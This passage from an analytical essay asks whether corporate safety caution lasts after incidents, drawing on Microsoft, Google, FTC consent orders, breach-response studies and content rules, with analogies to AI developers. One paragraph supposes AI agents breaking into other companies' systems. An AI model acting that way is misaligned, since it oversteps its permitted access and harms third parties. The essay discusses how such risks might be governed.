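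A procedure can also keep its name while people do less of the work behind it, much as NASA kept its regulations while its safety programme declined. Microsoft's own description doesn't show whether a Final Security Review in 2020 was as thorough as one in 2005. One outside observer, Unmitigated Risk, thought the Windows team had continued to do well compared with other teams at Microsoft. The reforms began in Windows, so this fits the idea that they last best where engineers first built them in, but it is only one person's impression.

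The Lifecycle did not prevent the 2023 intrusion either. Its designers built it mainly for products that a team finishes, reviews and ships. But a cloud service runs continuously, and its safety depends on routine tasks such as replacing keys. A reform can stay in force and still protect people less over time as the company's business moves beyond what the reform covers.

### Google's redesign after Operation Aurora

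Google went further than Microsoft and replaced the system that had failed. In January 2010 it disclosed that hackers based in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, also hit many other companies.

At that time most large companies guarded the edge of their network and largely trusted any computer inside it, so a hacker who got in could often move about freely. Google began a redesign called BeyondCorp, in which being on the office network gives a user no extra access. For each request to open an internal application, the system checks who the user is and whether the device is one that Google manages and considers secure.

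Google moved its staff to the new design over several years. Engineers recorded which applications people used, tested whether those would work without the trusted network, and then moved the users whose applications passed. A redesign like this is hard to reverse, because Google would have to rebuild the trusted network and reconnect applications to it, and staff would lose the ability to work from anywhere without special software. From 2020 Google also sold a version to other companies, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the design working.

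The Aurora intrusion may not have been the only cause of Google's security reform. Laptops, phones and cloud services were already weakening the old approach, and many companies that Aurora did not affect later adopted similar designs. Google might have made the change within a few years anyway. In that case, the intrusion brought the reform forward, and wider changes in technology helped to make it permanent.

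### Rich firms with demanding customers

Microsoft and Google could both afford expensive reforms, and both sell to customers who care about security. eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face* reported that Gates gave a commercial reason in his memo, warning that people would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work. Lipner and Howard also list market forces among the reasons software companies should take security seriously. If customer pressure sustained these reforms, the same reforms might fade at a poorer company or at one whose customers did not care about security.

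Microsoft's history suggests that customer pressure was weaker than this. By Rice's figures, Gates left the company with about half of the server market and over 90% of the desktop market. Rice argued that it had won them while putting security last, with "no apparent ill effect to Microsoft". Customers' demands also cannot easily explain why the procedure survived while the priority on security weakened over time, since Microsoft was rich throughout the period and sold to many of the same businesses and governments. How a company builds a reform therefore seems to matter independently of its wealth and its market.

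The two companies' wealth is harder to discount. Lipner and Howard argue that other organizations could adopt the Lifecycle at reasonable cost, but few could take 8,500 engineers off their work for two months to start it. Neither the Microsoft nor the Google case shows what happens when a company has to pay for safeguards while it is losing money.

Customer demand may also do less to sustain caution with AI agents. Microsoft's customers wanted their own systems protected, and Microsoft had to keep them as customers. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may not be the developer's customer and so could not threaten to leave. Lasting caution would then depend more on how hard the safeguards are to remove. By this reasoning, of the controls that OpenAI introduced after July 2026, the stricter isolation of model-written code looks more likely to last than the monitoring.

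## The view that caution lasts only while outsiders enforce it

Supporters of the enforcement view think how long a company stays cautious depends less on memory and engineering than on whether a regulator, a court or a large customer can punish it for dropping a safeguard.

The reasoning is a comparison of costs. Suppose a safeguard costs C dollars a year, and dropping it would raise the yearly chance of a penalty of F dollars by an amount p. Managers who care only about money will keep the safeguard while

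C < p · F

This inequality does not depend on how alarmed anyone was after the incident. When an order expires or a regulator stops checking, p · F falls, and the safeguard then only costs the company money.

*(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, by Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, gives a reason to think companies need outside pressure. A data breach hurts the customers whose details leak, but it often does little damage to the company's own operations. The company therefore pays for security while other people get much of the benefit.

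### Why customers rarely do the punishing

Customers could supply the pressure by leaving. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for this at Home Depot, a US home-improvement chain that lost 56 million payment card numbers to hackers in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of its main rival, Lowe's, within three miles with 114 stores that did not. If customers were angry enough to switch, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business. They found no such difference over the 20 weeks around the disclosure.

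Their sales estimate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a fall of 15% could have gone unnoticed. The figures for customer visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

*The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains why people stay with a company after a breach. A social network is useful only if one's friends are on it, and few customers can judge whether a rival is more secure. One US study did find that hospitals lost patients after a breach when there were other hospitals nearby. But in many markets, any punishment for a company that relaxes its security would have to come from a public authority.

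### How a consent order works

For US technology companies, that authority is often the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead it investigates, drafts a complaint and negotiates a settlement, which the company typically signs without admitting wrongdoing. After a public comment period, the commissioners vote to make the settlement a binding order. Each violation of the order can then cost the company more than $50,000, and a practice that affects millions of users may involve many violations.

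Most of these FTC orders last 20 years. Villafranco (2026) says the FTC has not seriously revisited this default in decades, though the comment, *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, comes from a law firm that favours a rethink. Under the usual wording, the 20 years restart if the government goes to court over a violation.

Twitter's first FTC order, from 2011, followed break-ins by hackers. It barred the company for 20 years from misleading users about security and required a security programme, which an independent auditor had to assess every other year for ten years, according to Southwest Ledger's *X Corp. wants FTC to set aside settlement order with Twitter*. The audits were therefore due to end halfway through the 20-year ban.

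A second order replaced it in 2022 and added a privacy programme. FTC staff can now demand documents and sworn answers within 14 days. The company's present owner, X Corp., complains about this power in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) and puts the cost of compliance at close to $17 million over four years, or about $4.25 million a year. The second order came with a $150 million penalty, so the break-even value of p in the inequality is 2.8%. A company that cared only about money would comply if neglecting its duties raised the yearly chance of another such penalty by more than that. With a penalty of $22.5 million, the break-even value would be 19%.

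State governments can also seek binding orders in court, which is one way that California's suit against OpenAI might end.

### Three companies that broke their orders

Google, Facebook and Twitter all paid penalties over conduct that the FTC said violated an existing order.

| Company | First order | When the alleged violation began | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2011 | Within months | A Stanford researcher found that Google was tracking users of Apple's Safari browser | $22.5 million (2012) |
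| Facebook | 2012 | Within about four months | Press reports in 2018 on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained users' data | $5 billion (2019) |
| Twitter | 2011 | After about two years | Twitter disclosed it in 2019 | $150 million (2022) |

Google had told Safari users that it would not track them with advertising cookies. According to the FTC, Facebook deceived people about how much they could control the privacy of their information. Twitter had collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure accounts and then used them to target advertisements.

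The violations began early in the orders, which suggests that the orders had never changed how the advertising teams worked. This timing is hard to reconcile with two of the views. If caution had faded slowly, the violations should have started late, after staff had moved on, and if the threat of a penalty were enough, there should have been few violations at all.

The penalties were also slow and uneven. Google's equaled about four hours of its 2012 revenue. Facebook's was about 9% of a year's revenue, but it came more than six years after the alleged violations began. Even a fine that large might not have deterred managers who give little weight to the distant future.

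Facebook's second order regulated much more of how the company was run. The FTC (2019) described an independent privacy committee on the board and several overlapping compliance channels. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had violated these terms too, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Pushes Back Against FTC Effort to Toughen Privacy Order* (2024). Meta has fought the case, and the allegation is still unproven.

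### Failed orders or visible lapses

Three of the world's best-known companies broke their orders within about two years, so critics can reasonably say that orders do little to restrain companies. But orders also make lapses easier to punish, and perhaps easier to detect, so a count of repeat offences may be a misleading measure of how well orders work.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company without an order misleads its users in 10% of years, and regulators catch and punish one case in five. The record then shows an offence in 2% of years. If an order cuts the true rate to 5% but raises the share of cases caught to three in five, the record shows an offence in 3% of years. Recorded offences rise by half even though misconduct has halved.

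It is doubtful that orders improve detection much. The required outside assessments did not uncover the problem in any of the three cases. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which assessed Facebook under the first order, judged the company's privacy controls effective in 2017, a year before the Cambridge Analytica reports. The orders mattered mainly after the problems were discovered, when they allowed the government to demand money for conduct that might otherwise have led only to a first settlement.

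There is better evidence that an order can prevent a violation. Soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, reports emerged that outsiders had received unrestricted access to its systems. According to Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, the FTC investigated and found that Musk had directed employees to do things that would have violated the order, but that longtime security staff stepped in with safeguards. The order bound a new owner who had not negotiated it and gave the staff a legal reason to resist, but it also depended on experienced people still being there.

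In 2002 the FTC placed a 20-year order on Microsoft's Passport, the login service that later became the Microsoft account, requiring a security programme and an outside assessment every two years. The order was due to expire in December 2022, a few months before the 2023 email intrusion. Microsoft had stopped replacing its old signing keys in 2021, before the order was due to end, so this is not a clear case of caution ending with enforcement. Supporters of the enforcement view could fairly answer that an order nobody actively polices is not really enforcement. But that makes the view harder to test, because almost any lapse under an order can then count as a failure to police it.

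Comparing companies under orders with similar companies that the FTC chose to leave alone would settle the matter, but this would be hard to do because companies usually come under orders for something they have already done wrong. The 2011 and 2012 orders also provide no evidence yet of what happens when an order expires. They were set to run until 2031 or 2032, and the 20 years began again for Facebook and Twitter.

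### Settlements that fix a security budget

Some settlements specify how much a company must spend on security. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a US credit bureau. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with federal and state authorities. In a separate settlement with consumers who had sued, it promised to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years.

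In 2021, a breach at T-Mobile exposed data on more than 76 million people. In a 2022 settlement with customers, the company agreed to pay $350 million for claims and to spend an extra $150 million on data security across 2022 and 2023. In November 2022, an intruder began copying data on about 37 million customer accounts, which T-Mobile did not notice until January 2023.

No breach of comparable size at Equifax became public in the five years after its settlement. The spending requirement is not a sound explanation for the difference between Equifax and T-Mobile. Equifax had already planned to spend about $1.25 billion on technology and security between 2018 and 2020, so the promised minimum may have changed little. T-Mobile's extra $75 million a year was about 0.1% of its revenue, and the intruder broke in before much of the money could have had any effect.

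Courts can check a spending requirement fairly easily, which makes it attractive to negotiators, but the company may spend the money on the wrong things. When T-Mobile settled with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, in 2024, it agreed to spend another $15.75 million on security and pay the same amount as a penalty. This time the terms also included specific controls, such as phishing-resistant logins and stronger separation within its network. If the arguments about Microsoft and Google are right, these controls are more likely to outlast the settlement than a temporary budget increase.

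### Larger fines and compulsory disclosure

There are too few individual settlements to analyse statistically, but changes in the law affect thousands of companies at once. The UK strengthened the fining powers of its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in two steps. From 2015 the ICO could fine companies for serious breaches of electronic marketing rules without proving substantial damage or distress. In 2018 its maximum fine for data-protection violations rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of annual global turnover, whichever is greater.

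Koutroumpis and colleagues used more than 5,000 ICO actions to identify the industries most exposed to enforcement, then compared job advertisements in those industries with advertisements in less exposed ones within the same local labour markets. The share of advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% in the exposed industries after the first change and was 52% higher after the second, both from a low base of about 1%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2015, which makes the comparison more credible, although the first effect is less robust when manufacturing is left out.

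The number of strict ICO actions gradually declined after lawmakers approved a higher maximum fine, but demand for cybersecurity staff kept growing. Companies seem to have responded more to the fine they might face than to how often the regulator issued fines. A credible threat may sustain caution for some years without constant punishment.

The study cannot show that caution would end if the threat did, because penalties only became tougher during the period it covers, which ends in 2020. It also relies on job advertisements, which may not have led to hires. In the exposed industries, the stronger regime reduced the rate at which new firms started by up to 12% and raised the rate at which firms closed by up to 13%.

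Laws that mainly force companies to admit breaches have had weaker effects. California passed the first such law in the US in 2002. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured how companies responded by examining the software behind their websites, using records saved by the Internet Archive. The full collection covers 213,810 companies. For the main test, he used firms with mostly local customers, such as restaurants and grocery shops, because such firms outside California had little reason to react to its law.

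The law led Californian firms to run server software that was 1.8–2.8% newer, or about ten days newer on average. Murciano-Goroff calls this effect modest. Newer software is associated with fewer successful attacks, but ten days make little difference. For a busy healthcare website, the yearly chance of a publicly reported hack was about 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software.

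Studies disagree on whether breach notification laws reduce data breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* examined the laws of all 50 states and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also compared states that adopted laws at different times, but found a significant reduction. It reports that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weak controls. The findings may conflict because disclosure laws make more breaches public, so the reported number can stay level while the true number falls.

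### When a corporate monitor leaves

Prosecutors sometimes go further than regular assessments and require a company to pay for a corporate monitor, an independent outsider who watches its conduct from inside, often for two or three years. If caution depends on outside enforcement, misconduct should rise after the monitor leaves. There is little research on this, partly because monitors' reports are usually confidential. In 2017 a US appeals court blocked the release of even a redacted monitor's report on the bank HSBC.

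Boeing shows what can happen without an independent monitor. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, prosecutors agreed in January 2021 to defer a fraud charge for three years if Boeing improved its compliance, but they did not require an independent monitor to check that it did. On 5 January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had violated the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, even though it had been under threat of prosecution throughout. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, under a new deal that required a compliance consultant but again no independent monitor.

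Monitors may also become rarer. In May 2025 the Justice Department's criminal division told its prosecutors to impose them more narrowly and to review those already in place.

### Orders that end early

A 20-year FTC order spans five presidential terms, which matters if caution lasts only as long as enforcement. The FTC can reopen an order when facts or law have changed, or when it decides that the public interest requires it. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency says that reopening an order on this ground needs no stronger public-interest case than issuing it did.

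That document ended an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. In December 2024, the FTC banned Rytr from offering a service that generates customer reviews. The order was supposed to last 20 years, but the FTC lifted it a year later, after the commission's membership had changed. The new majority held that the original complaint had not described any violation of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the reversal the first result of a White House plan that required the FTC to review all its existing orders. The case is weak evidence about safety reforms because no serious incident led to the order, but it does show that a long-term duty can end quickly.

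A larger test came in May, when X Corp. asked the FTC to cancel Twitter's second order, or at least end it in 2026 instead of 2042. X Corp. argues that everyone responsible for the old failures has left, that other laws already require the same protections, and that the order diverts engineers from AI. It also says that its independent assessor found no material violations.

Within two weeks of Musk's takeover, the heads of privacy, security and compliance had all resigned. X treats the turnover as a fresh start, but if Broekema is right that the lessons of a crisis are held largely in people's memories, the loss of those people is a reason to keep the order. A clean assessment could also support either side, since it might mean that the company no longer needs supervision or that the supervision is working.

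The FTC (2026) took comments on the petition until July and said it would then vote. No decision was public by early December. Twelve states support X, while privacy groups oppose it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). BCSA (2026), California's business and consumer services agency, calls the petition a request for a pardon and notes that the commissioners approved the order 4–0. In *FTC Should Update Procedural Rules*, the think tank TechFreedom argues instead that the FTC has too much power to coerce companies into settling, and calls for general rules for consent orders that would stay stable when the agency's leadership changes.

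Swift (2026) judges in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* that a victory for X would probably lead other large technology companies to ask for the same relief. Meta is already contesting its order on different grounds. It denies that the FTC can tighten the terms without a court, and a federal judge was still hearing arguments about jurisdiction in November 2026, more than three years after the FTC proposed the change, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

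The political risk to such orders grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' independence from the president (Law360, *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*). A president who wants lighter regulation can now press the commission more directly to drop old orders. A later president can press for new ones, but neither can easily restore the expertise that a company lost before the new orders.

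## Whether security spending stays higher after a breach

Most data breaches never lead to a consent order, so most breached companies decide for themselves how much to spend on security afterwards. Researchers can compare these companies with others that had no breach, and they have hundreds of cases, far more than there are pauses in AI training. If caution fades, the gap in spending between the two groups should close within a few years, but if incidents leave lasting change, part of it should remain. If caution depends on outsiders, the gap should be widest at the companies that outsiders watch most closely, and it should disappear when they stop watching.

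### Whom companies hire

Researchers call a company's response to a breach substantive if it addresses the weakness that let the hackers in, and symbolic if it addresses the lawsuits and bad press that follow.

Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, looked for substantive and symbolic responses in job advertisements. They counted advertisements for security analysts, database administrators and similar staff as substantive, and those for lawyers and public relations staff as symbolic. The labels are rough, since a privacy lawyer may stop a company from collecting data it cannot protect, and a security analyst can do little if managers ignore their advice.

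The study matched about 200 million US job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 to a public list of breaches. The final sample has 1,435 companies that suffered a breach and 87,628 that did not. For each breached company, the study compared the six months before its first recorded breach became public with the six months after.

The breaches were spread over ten years, which makes this a staggered difference-in-differences design. A recession or a famous hack in a single month is therefore unlikely to explain the rise that follows them, though it could distort a study of one breach. The regression also uses a separate baseline for each company and adjusts for the year and for seasonal hiring in each industry.

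Breached companies advertised 31% more security jobs per month after their breaches than before, but their advertisements for all jobs also rose by 26%. Most of the increase in security jobs was therefore probably ordinary growth, which is why the comparison group is needed.

After these adjustments, a breach raised the chance that a company advertised a security job in a given month by 2.1 percentage points. Breached companies advertised such jobs in about 25% of months on average, so the relative increase was roughly 8%. In the version of the study that MIS Quarterly published in 2025, the researchers estimate that the hiring response added an average of $61,961 a year in wages for security, public relations and legal staff combined. That is less than the cost of one experienced security engineer in the United States, but the average includes many breached companies that advertised no extra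 jobs.

Several checks suggest that the breaches caused the increase. Hacks and card fraud raised the chance of advertising a security job by 3.6 points, while lost laptops and stolen paper files had no significant effect. Advertisements for unrelated jobs did not increase significantly either. Before the breaches, hiring in the two groups had moved in parallel.

The increase came almost entirely from service industries such as finance and retail, where companies hold sensitive data about individuals. Manufacturers and construction companies barely reacted.

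Symbolic hiring rose by the same 2.1 points. The published version reports that companies often recruited public relations staff before security staff, as does *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), an earlier working paper. The 2022 draft counts lawyers and public relations staff together and shows almost no difference in timing. The chance of an advertisement for these symbolic jobs rose by 1.5 points in the first three months and 3.9 points in the next three, compared with 1.3 and 3.4 points for security jobs. A company probably needs press officers within days but lawyers only when lawsuits arrive, so combining the two groups may hide an early increase in hiring for public relations.

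### The effect of public scrutiny

Bana and colleagues also measured how much each breach increased press coverage that mentioned both the company and a breach. Where coverage rose sharply, the chance of a security job advertisement rose by 6.6 percentage points, about three times the average effect, and symbolic hiring did not change significantly. Breaches with little coverage led to small increases in both kinds of hiring. When the researchers used Google searches instead of press coverage, the effect on security hiring was 6.0 percentage points.

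Newspapers don't choose breaches at random, so the comparison could reflect how serious each breach was. The researchers found that the number of stolen records explained little of the coverage once they excluded 21 breaches of more than a million records each. But a breach can be serious in other ways. A theft of medical files might attract reporters and require more security staff even if it affected few patients.

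If the scrutiny effect is real, it supports part of the enforcement view, because outside attention changed what companies did even without a penalty. The researchers measured attention in the month of the breach, and hiring generally picked up around the third month, so the response seems to have outlasted at least the initial publicity.

Companies can partly control how much scrutiny they get. Bana and colleagues cite a study by Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), who found that companies may time their breach announcements for days with a lot of other news. The median company lost $85 million in market value on such a day, rather than $347 million. A company that avoids attention may also avoid the pressure that leads to substantive hiring.

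### When the extra hiring ends

The study doesn't show when the extra hiring ended. In its monthly estimates, breached companies looked no different from the others until two months after the announcement. From the third month, they were about three percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, and the effect was still rising in the sixth month, when the estimates stop.

The hiring response was still present at six months, when the study's data end, so it may have faded in the seventh month or lasted for years. The study is therefore not proof that companies care about security only briefly, or that the change lasts.

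Spending could stay higher even if the job advertisements stopped soon after the breach, because the new employees may stay for years. Suppose a company hires ten extra security staff after a breach and then returns to its usual rate of recruitment. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year and the company doesn't replace them, half will be gone after about three years. If it replaces everyone who leaves, the increase is permanent, but an outsider who counts advertisements would see only a short burst followed by normal turnover.

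Job advertisements can also make security spending look higher than it is. An advertisement may never lead to a hire, and a company might recruit security analysts while cutting its budget for outside consultants. Bana and colleagues could not observe contractors or training for existing staff.

### Security tools after a ransomware attack

The best evidence on longer periods comes from the security products that companies install. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) studied 102 US organizations hit in 2019 or 2020 by ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They matched each organization to one of similar size in the same narrow industry that had reported no attack, and used a commercial database to compare the two groups' security products in 2018 and 2022.

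The researchers measured the breadth of a company's protection in two main ways. They counted how many of the five basic security functions recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology its products cover: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. They also counted how many of twelve product categories, such as firewalls or email security, its products fall into. Separately, they looked at four core categories and at the total number of products.

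The difference-in-differences estimates follow from the group averages.

| Measure | Attacked firms, 2018 to 2022 | Matched firms, 2018 to 2022 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions (of 5) | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.88 − 0.42 = 0.46 |
| Product categories (of 12) | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 2.44 − 1.58 = 0.86 |
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 |
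| Total products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 4.08 − 2.65 = 1.43 |

The regression estimates are 0.47 functions, 0.86 product categories and 0.64 core categories, all statistically significant. For total products the estimate is 1.51, slightly more than the averages imply, with a standard error of 0.93, so the true effect could be anything from a small fall to a gain of more than three products. This result is inconclusive and does not show that attacked firms bought no more products than the others.

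About half of the attacked firms' gain in security functions would probably have happened anyway, since the matched firms also improved. The exception was the core categories, where attacked firms expanded their coverage while the matched firms made no progress in four years. These categories are firewalls, login controls, protection for individual devices, and software that collects and analyses security records.

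The attacks took place at least a year before the 2022 records and up to four years before. A gap of this size after so long is hard to reconcile with a very fast fade. Suppose that an average of two and a half years had passed, that the firms made all their changes soon after the attack, and that the gain then decayed with a half-life of one year. To have 0.47 functions left, the initial gain must have been

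0.47 · 2^2.5 ≈ 2.7

Attacked firms would then have gone from about 1.5 functions to more than four almost immediately. That seems unlikely, because only about one site in ten in the database had products for four functions in 2022. With a half-life of two years, the initial gain would be about 1.1 functions, which is plausible. But the sample is too small to settle this. At the low end of the margin of error, the lasting gain is only about 0.14 functions, and a half-life of one year would then fit.

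Hajizada and colleagues report broadly the same pattern for firms attacked in 2019 and firms attacked in 2020. This also hints that the gains were not fading quickly, because if they were, the firms attacked in 2019 should have had less left in 2022. But only about a third of the attacks were in 2019, so the researchers might have missed a moderate difference.

The database is a possible source of error because its owner changed how it classified products between 2018 and 2022. This doesn't bias the comparison if it affected both groups equally. But the researchers found that attacked firms shifted toward the largest vendors and toward vendors that sell several kinds of security product. If the newer system recorded those vendors more completely, it would exaggerate the attacked firms' gains.

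The database also does not show whether anyone uses the products. A company may install software that records suspicious logins and then stop reading the alerts. Four years after an attack, the average firm still had products for fewer than half of the five functions.

### More money, fewer new projects

Company accounts cover the months between these two studies, but they do not list security spending separately. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) matched 338 cyber incidents at listed US companies with similar companies and followed their quarterly accounts for a year. Overheads, which include administration, marketing and legal fees, were 4.4% higher in the first quarter after the one in which the attack became public, 7.1% higher in the second, 6.8% higher in the third and 5.6% higher in the fourth.

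These estimates suggest that spending peaked after about six months, but we can't tell whether it then declined, because the difference between 7.1% and 5.6% is well within the margin of error. The last estimate is only weakly significant, but that doesn't mean spending was back to normal after a year.

The pattern also depended on the kind of attack. After data breaches, companies borrowed more and invested more in property and equipment. Mutallimov and colleagues found no such rise after ransomware, which mostly disrupted operations and reduced earnings. This is consistent with the finding that ransomware victims added security tools, because security software is a small item in a large company's accounts, and companies usually record subscriptions to it as running costs, not equipment.

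Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, found that breached companies tended to spend more intensively on information technology but invested less in new technology. They explain this with the theories of failure learning, in which an organization changes its ways after something goes wrong, and threat rigidity, in which an organization under threat becomes more conservative and resists change. Companies that placed a high value on innovation cut their new investments less, and those with a strong culture of quality increased their overall IT spending intensity more.

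A company that pauses new projects to repair old ones may be acting sensibly, since every new system can bring new weaknesses. But some of the most durable reforms start as new projects, as Google's redesign of its network after Operation Aurora did. A company affected by threat rigidity would be less likely to attempt such a project. The shift toward large, established vendors that Hajizada and colleagues found is consistent with the same conservative instinct, though a company may also have good technical reasons to buy from them.

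According to Hajizada and colleagues, Kwon and Johnson (2014) found in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* that investing before an incident was more effective and more cost-effective than investing afterwards, and was followed by fewer breaches. Better-managed organizations may be more likely to invest early, which could explain part of the difference. If the finding holds outside healthcare, safety improves less after a breach than the rise in spending suggests.

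In IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* surveys, 51% of breached organizations said in 2023 that they planned to increase security investment. The share rose to 63% in 2024 and fell to 49% in 2025. The surveys record plans rather than spending, and each covers a different group of organizations, so they don't establish whether any organization followed through. In two of the three years, though, about half of the organizations did not plan an increase even while the breach was recent. Some of these may have already spent the money or considered their security adequate.

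### Weak pressure from investors and customers

Bana and colleagues say the hiring response is small and probably less than would be best for society. Like Koutroumpis and colleagues, they blame weak incentives. Investors and customers could strengthen those incentives by punishing breached companies, but most studies find that any punishment is mild and short.

Share prices usually recover quickly. Dissent (2018) reports in *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price* that Russell Lange and Eric Burger found that breached companies' shares did 1.13% worse than their peers' in the first three days but had caught up by the 14th day. Bana and colleagues cite a review that found a typical short-term loss of only 0.3%, apart from a few catastrophic incidents.

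Mutallimov and colleagues describe research that found losses of 15% to 18% in the year after a breach, and other research in which some companies' shares rose. They think share prices reflect investors' mood as well as real costs. Their own results support this, since earnings fell over several quarters, a decline that a study of a few trading days would miss. A manager who watches only the share price may therefore underestimate what a breach costs.

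Investors also reward companies for near misses. *Does Ransomware Make Investors "WannaCry"?* (2025), published in MIS Quarterly, compared ransomware attacks that did severe damage with near misses, in which the company avoided disruption. Severe attacks reduced share prices by 4.40%, while near misses raised them by 2.87%. A near miss may show that a company's defences work, or the company may have been lucky and still have a weakness that the next attacker will exploit. If investors treat every near miss as good news, managers have less reason to look for the weakness.

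Customers mostly stay with a company after a breach. In a 2016 survey by the research organization RAND, only 11% of people notified of a breach said they stopped dealing with the company, and 77% were highly satisfied with its response (*Policy Currents*, 2019). People's answers may not match what they do, but studies of behaviour and attitudes also suggest that most customers stay. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* found that after a breach exposed more than 380 million customer records at a hospitality company, its revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* reports that customers' trust drops sharply but largely recovers within six months.

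Breached companies began to advertise more security jobs in about the third month, by which time share prices had typically recovered and revenue at the hospitality company was recovering too. Managers may have approved the jobs during the initial alarm and needed weeks to write the advertisements. But pressure from falling sales or share prices cannot easily explain why the effect on job advertisements was still growing in the sixth month.

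Lenders may stay cautious for longer. In research that the American Accounting Association describes, banks demanded more collateral and stricter conditions from companies that had suffered breaches. They were more lenient with companies that took remedial action, such as bringing in outside specialists or drawing up plans to improve security. Loan conditions can last for years, so lenders might keep companies cautious without a regulator. However, a plan costs much less than the improvement it describes, and a company might satisfy a bank with the plan alone.

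Some investors also seem to look beyond the first days after a breach. NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, advises breached companies to disclose quickly and demonstrate concrete improvements, because what they do in the following months affects how risky investors think they are. That gives managers a reason to keep working on security for those months, but probably not for much longer.

### Brief hiring and lasting tools

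After a breach, a company may need extra people to choose, install and connect new security products, but far fewer to run them. It could therefore stop recruiting after a year and still have broader protection three years later. If so, attention fades as the theory of forgetting predicts, but the changes made soon after the breach remain, as they did at Microsoft.

The two studies fit this account but don't establish it, because nobody has shown that the hiring was brief. Bana and colleagues studied breaches of many kinds and tracked recruitment over six months, while Hajizada and colleagues studied ransomware and checked installed products once, in 2022. Neither study measured both staff and tools at the same company, so it is unknown whether the companies that hired were also the ones that kept better tools.

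Tools that mainly produce alerts become less useful as the people who understand them leave. If hiring falls back while the tools stay, a company could look just as cautious in a product database but be slower to notice an intruder. Nobody knows how much of the gain of 0.47 functions comes from alert-producing tools.

Neither study measured whether the companies became safer. To measure that, researchers would need to know how often the companies suffered later attacks. Even those counts could mislead, because companies with better detection discover more intrusions, so a company that finds three small intrusions in a year may be safer than one that finds none.

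A better test would track the same breached companies for at least five years, recording their security staff, tools in active use and total spending each year. It would also check what happened at companies with heavily publicized breaches once the coverage ended. If those companies dropped their extra spending but kept their better-protected systems, the view that caution fades would be right about spending but wrong about systems. If spending stayed higher only at companies with demanding lenders or regulators, or with settlements that set a security budget, that would be the strongest evidence yet that lasting increases depend on enforcement.

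## Whether content rules and use restrictions outlast the scandal

Companies usually announce when they ban a type of content or turn away a type of customer, and they often announce when they end such a rule. This makes the rules easier to date than security budgets, which companies rarely publish. Technology companies adopted the eleven measures below voluntarily, under pressure from the public, politicians or their own staff, and no regulator could punish a company for dropping one. If caution lasts only while outsiders enforce it, most of these measures should have ended soon after the scandal.

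### Eleven measures and their dates

| Measure | Trigger | Start | End | Company's reason for ending it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's halt to US political ads | Fear of confusion after the 2020 election | 3 Nov 2020 | 4 Mar 2021 | It was a temporary measure | 4 |
| Facebook's emergency changes to its news feed | False claims about the 2020 election | Nov 2020 | About 8 Mar 2021 | Warning signs had returned to earlier levels | 4 |
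| Meta's special penalties for Donald Trump | His return after the suspension below | Feb 2023 | 12 Jul 2024 | Voters should hear all nominees on the same basis | 17 |
| Meta's suspension of Trump | The attack on the US Capitol | 7 Jan 2021 | Feb 2023 | The risk to public safety had receded | 25 |
| YouTube's ban on false claims of fraud in the 2020 election | Criticism that YouTube was letting them spread | 9 Dec 2020 | 2 Jun 2023 | It limited political speech without clearly reducing harm | 30 |
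| Twitter's COVID-19 misinformation rule | The pandemic | May 2020 | 23 Nov 2022 | None in the notice | 30 |
| Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons | Staff protests over a Pentagon project | Jun 2018 | 4 Feb 2025 | Global competition, and the need for democracies to lead in AI | 80 |
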